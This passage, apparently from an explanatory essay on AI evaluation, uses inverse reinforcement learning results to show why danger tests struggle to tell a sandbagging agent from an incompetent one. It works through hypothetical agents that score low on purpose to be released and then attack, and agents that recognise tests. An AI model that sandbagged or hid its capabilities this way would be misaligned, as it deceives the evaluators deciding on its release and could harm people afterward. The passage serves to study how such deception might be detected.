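### The motive inside the null hypothesis

Testers need the sandbagger's policy to calculate $f_0$, and they need its reward function to calculate that policy. The reward-identification assumption gives them a reward function, but the assumption also produces the burst of danger at the end.

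An agent that cares only about what it can do after release gains nothing from such a burst. If it plays $a_5$ in all 50 rounds, its scores have the same probabilities as the incompetent agent's, so the test clears both agents equally often. At a threshold of 500, it clears them nearly always. A test that recognises incompetence more reliably also clears this sandbagger more reliably.

Testers who guessed the motive correctly could put this agent's policy into the null hypothesis instead. But then $f_0$ and $f_1$ would be the same formula, and the ratio would be 1 for every list of scores, however long the test.

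The test can also flag agents that hide nothing. An agent that completes every task it is given plays $a_1$ until the testers shut it down. Its high early scores are far more likely from the modelled sandbagger than from an agent stuck with $a_5$, so the ratio points to sandbagging.

An honest agent of middling ability might always play $a_4$, which scores 25 on average. In a round where the sandbagger would have played $a_1$, a score of 0 multiplies the ratio by 95, a score of 20 divides it by 5 and a score of 90 divides it by 75. Averaged over $a_4$'s scores, the logarithm of the ratio changes by only about −0.04 in such a round. These rounds barely favour either verdict on average, so the verdict depends largely on luck.

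### What a choice reveals about a goal

Inferring an agent's reward function from its behaviour is a problem known as inverse reinforcement learning. The one-round example shows why it is hard. Let $u_1$ be what the safe action's score of 1 is worth to the agent in the test, $u_5$ what the dangerous action's score of 5 is worth, and $V$, as before, the value of a released round over a round spent shut down. Since the dangerous action leads to shutdown 30% of the time, the agent prefers the safe one when

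$$u_1 + V\,T' \ge 0.7\,(u_5 + V\,T'), \quad \text{or} \quad u_1 - 0.7\,u_5 + 0.3\,V\,T' \ge 0.$$

If the testers see the agent play safe when $T' = 10$, they learn only that this inequality holds. Dyer and colleagues' agent satisfies it, with $u_1 = 1$, $u_5 = 5$ and $V = 6.5$. An agent that only wants to do harmless work after release also satisfies it, with $u_1 = u_5 = 0$ and $V = 5$. The value of a full break-in during the test doesn't appear in the inequality, because the agent never keeps those points.

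Ng and Russell proved a general version in 2000, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. In the form given by Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, $R$ lists the reward for being in each state, the matrix $P_a$ holds the probabilities of moving between states under action $a$, and $P_\pi$ holds those under the agent's policy. The number $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much the agent discounts the future. The policy is optimal if and only if, for every action $a$,

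$$(P_\pi - P_a)(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R \ge 0.$$

The product $(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R$ is the total reward the agent can expect from each state if it follows its policy. The condition therefore requires that departing from the policy for one step never raises that expected total.

Like the inequality in the one-round example, this condition rules out some reward functions and leaves many others. The reward function $R = 0$ always remains, since an agent that wants nothing has no reason to prefer any action to another. Ng and Russell suggested choosing the reward function that makes the observed policy stand out most clearly from its alternatives. This is a sensible way to pick a candidate, but it doesn't show that the agent has that goal.

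### Unlimited data doesn't settle it

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out exactly what remains unknown about a reward function even with unlimited data. An observer who knows every optimal action in every state still can't tell which of the reward functions with those same optimal actions is the true one.

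An observer can learn more about what an agent wants if the agent occasionally makes mistakes that follow a known pattern. Skalse and colleagues consider an agent that takes action $a$ in state $s$ with probability proportional to $e^{\beta A(s,a)}$, where $A(s,a)$ is zero for the best action and more negative for worse ones. This agent makes small mistakes more often than large ones, so the observer can infer from how often it makes each mistake how strongly it prefers one action to another. If the observer knows $\beta$, only two kinds of change to the reward function remain undetectable.

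One of them shifts reward between earlier and later steps in a way that cancels out. For example, an agent could get a bonus for entering a state and lose the same amount, adjusted for discounting, when it leaves. The other redistributes reward among the possible results of an action without changing the average. Take a released round in which a break-in attempt scores 5 with probability 0.7 and 10 with probability 0.3. An agent that values these results at 5 and 10 expects 6.5 from the attempt, and so does an agent that values them at 2 and 17. Without a threshold, the two agents behave identically.

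If the odds then change to fifty-fifty, the first agent expects 7.5 from the attempt and the second expects 9.5. The first would therefore take an alternative worth 8 to both, while the second would still attack. Skalse and colleagues proved a much stronger result for data that can't detect redistribution. For any choice of average rewards for the actions whose results have different odds in the second environment, some reward function gives those averages and still fits everything seen in the first. The theorem requires the reward to depend on an action's result and not just on the action, and a danger score meets this requirement.

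This is a serious problem for danger tests, because a practice network and the real internet respond differently to an attack. The agent also never reaches a released round during the test, so evaluators can infer limits on what such rounds could be worth to it only from how willing it is to give up points for them.

### Wanting to fail and failing to get what one wants

So far, we have assumed that the observer knows how well the agent pursues its goal. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) dropped this assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They separate the reward function from the planner, which turns a reward function into a policy. They proved that for every policy and every reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. The proof is trivial, since one such planner ignores the reward function and always produces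 that policy.

One might hope to rule out such contrived planners by preferring simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function together. They showed that three silly explanations are always among the simplest:

- The agent wants nothing and behaves as it does regardless.
- It wants to do exactly what it does, and does so perfectly.
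- It wants the opposite, and always picks the worst action available.

Reversing both the goal and the planner also gives an explanation about as simple as the original. Suppose an agent fails every hacking task. It might want to break in and choose its actions as badly as possible, or want to fail and choose them perfectly. An evaluator cannot use the record or a preference for simplicity to tell which explanation is right. Both results assume a reasonable programming language, in which operations such as reversing a goal take little code.

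Armstrong and Mindermann wrote about inferring what people want, but their mathematics applies to any agent with a policy. They also argue, less formally, that the explanations people would find sensible are more complicated than the silly ones. Choosing a sensible explanation therefore requires assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They call these normative assumptions, and observation alone can't supply them. Dyer and colleagues make very strong assumptions of this kind. They assume that the sandbagger plans perfectly and that its reward is exactly its danger score, and that the incompetent agent can only play $a_5$.

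*Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) proves a related result for agents that can tell when they are being tested. Suppose testers observe an agent in a finite number of situations, and two hypotheses about its alignment predict the same behaviour in all of them but different behaviour elsewhere. The testers then cannot determine which hypothesis is right from any test confined to those situations. This follows almost directly from the assumptions, and the paper presents it as a conditional limit, not a universal impossibility. But such hypotheses are easy to construct if the agent can recognise a test.

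### Changing the test to learn more

Observers can learn more by changing the agent's environment. In an example from Amin and Singh, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest route to one square. The observer can't tell whether the agent also likes a second square it passes on the way. Moving the walls reveals that it does. In another maze, the agent prefers the second square when that square is at most 4 steps away and the first is at least 11 steps away.

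Amin and Singh proved that an experimenter who can set up any environment can work out an optimal agent's reward function to any desired accuracy. The experimenter first finds the agent's favourite and least favourite states by offering it choices between pairs. For each remaining state, the experimenter lets the agent either stay there or take a gamble between those two, and adjusts the odds until the agent switches. The number of experiments grows only with the logarithm of the number of states.

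The experimenter still can't rule out that the agent wants nothing at all, and can't detect a change that multiplies every reward by the same positive number or adds the same amount to each. Adding a constant is harmless here, unlike in the bandit model, because it applies to every state, including any in which the agent is shut down.

Testers of AI models have much less freedom than this, but they can vary the rules of the test or what the agent believes about them. In the one-round example, if an agent starts to play safe when it expects two released rounds instead of one, it must give up between $0.3V$ and $0.6V$ in the test by playing safe. Changing what the threshold does can distinguish between other explanations, as the predictions below show. These predictions assume a long release and an agent that believes what it learns about the rules.

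| Agent | High total blocks release | Total has no effect on release | Low total blocks release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants danger points, in the test and after | Scores low | Scores high | Scores high |
| Wants only to do harm after release | Scores low | Has no reason to score high | Scores high |
| Wants only to do harmless work after release | Scores low | Has no reason to score high | Scores high |
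| Can't do the tasks | Scores low | Scores low | Scores low |

The last column separates the agents that can do the tasks from the one that can't. The likelihood-ratio test fails to do this for an agent that cares only about release. The middle column picks out the agent that values points in the test itself. OpenAI's reversed test of o3 used a form of this comparison, and Højmark and colleagues' method of training beliefs into a model could make each version more credible. An agent that suspected the purpose of the comparison could still score low every time, but it would not be released in the version where a low total blocks release.

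None of the three versions separates the agent that wants to do harm from the one that wants to do harmless work. According to Skalse and colleagues, combining two sources of data leaves less uncertainty than either alone if each rules out some reward functions that the other allows. More versions of the same threshold wouldn't meet this condition for these two agents, because both want release equally and get nothing from the test.

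Skalse and colleagues also point out that an observer often doesn't need to know the exact reward function. Uncertainty about it is harmless if every candidate would lead to the same decision. A tester doesn't need to know whether an agent values a full break-in at 10 or at 17 if it would attack hospitals either way. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, similarly use an agent's past behaviour to derive bounds on what it will do in a new environment, assuming that a model of the world guides its actions. But for the two agents that want only to be released, the tester doesn't know whether they would do harm after release, and the decision to release them depends on that.
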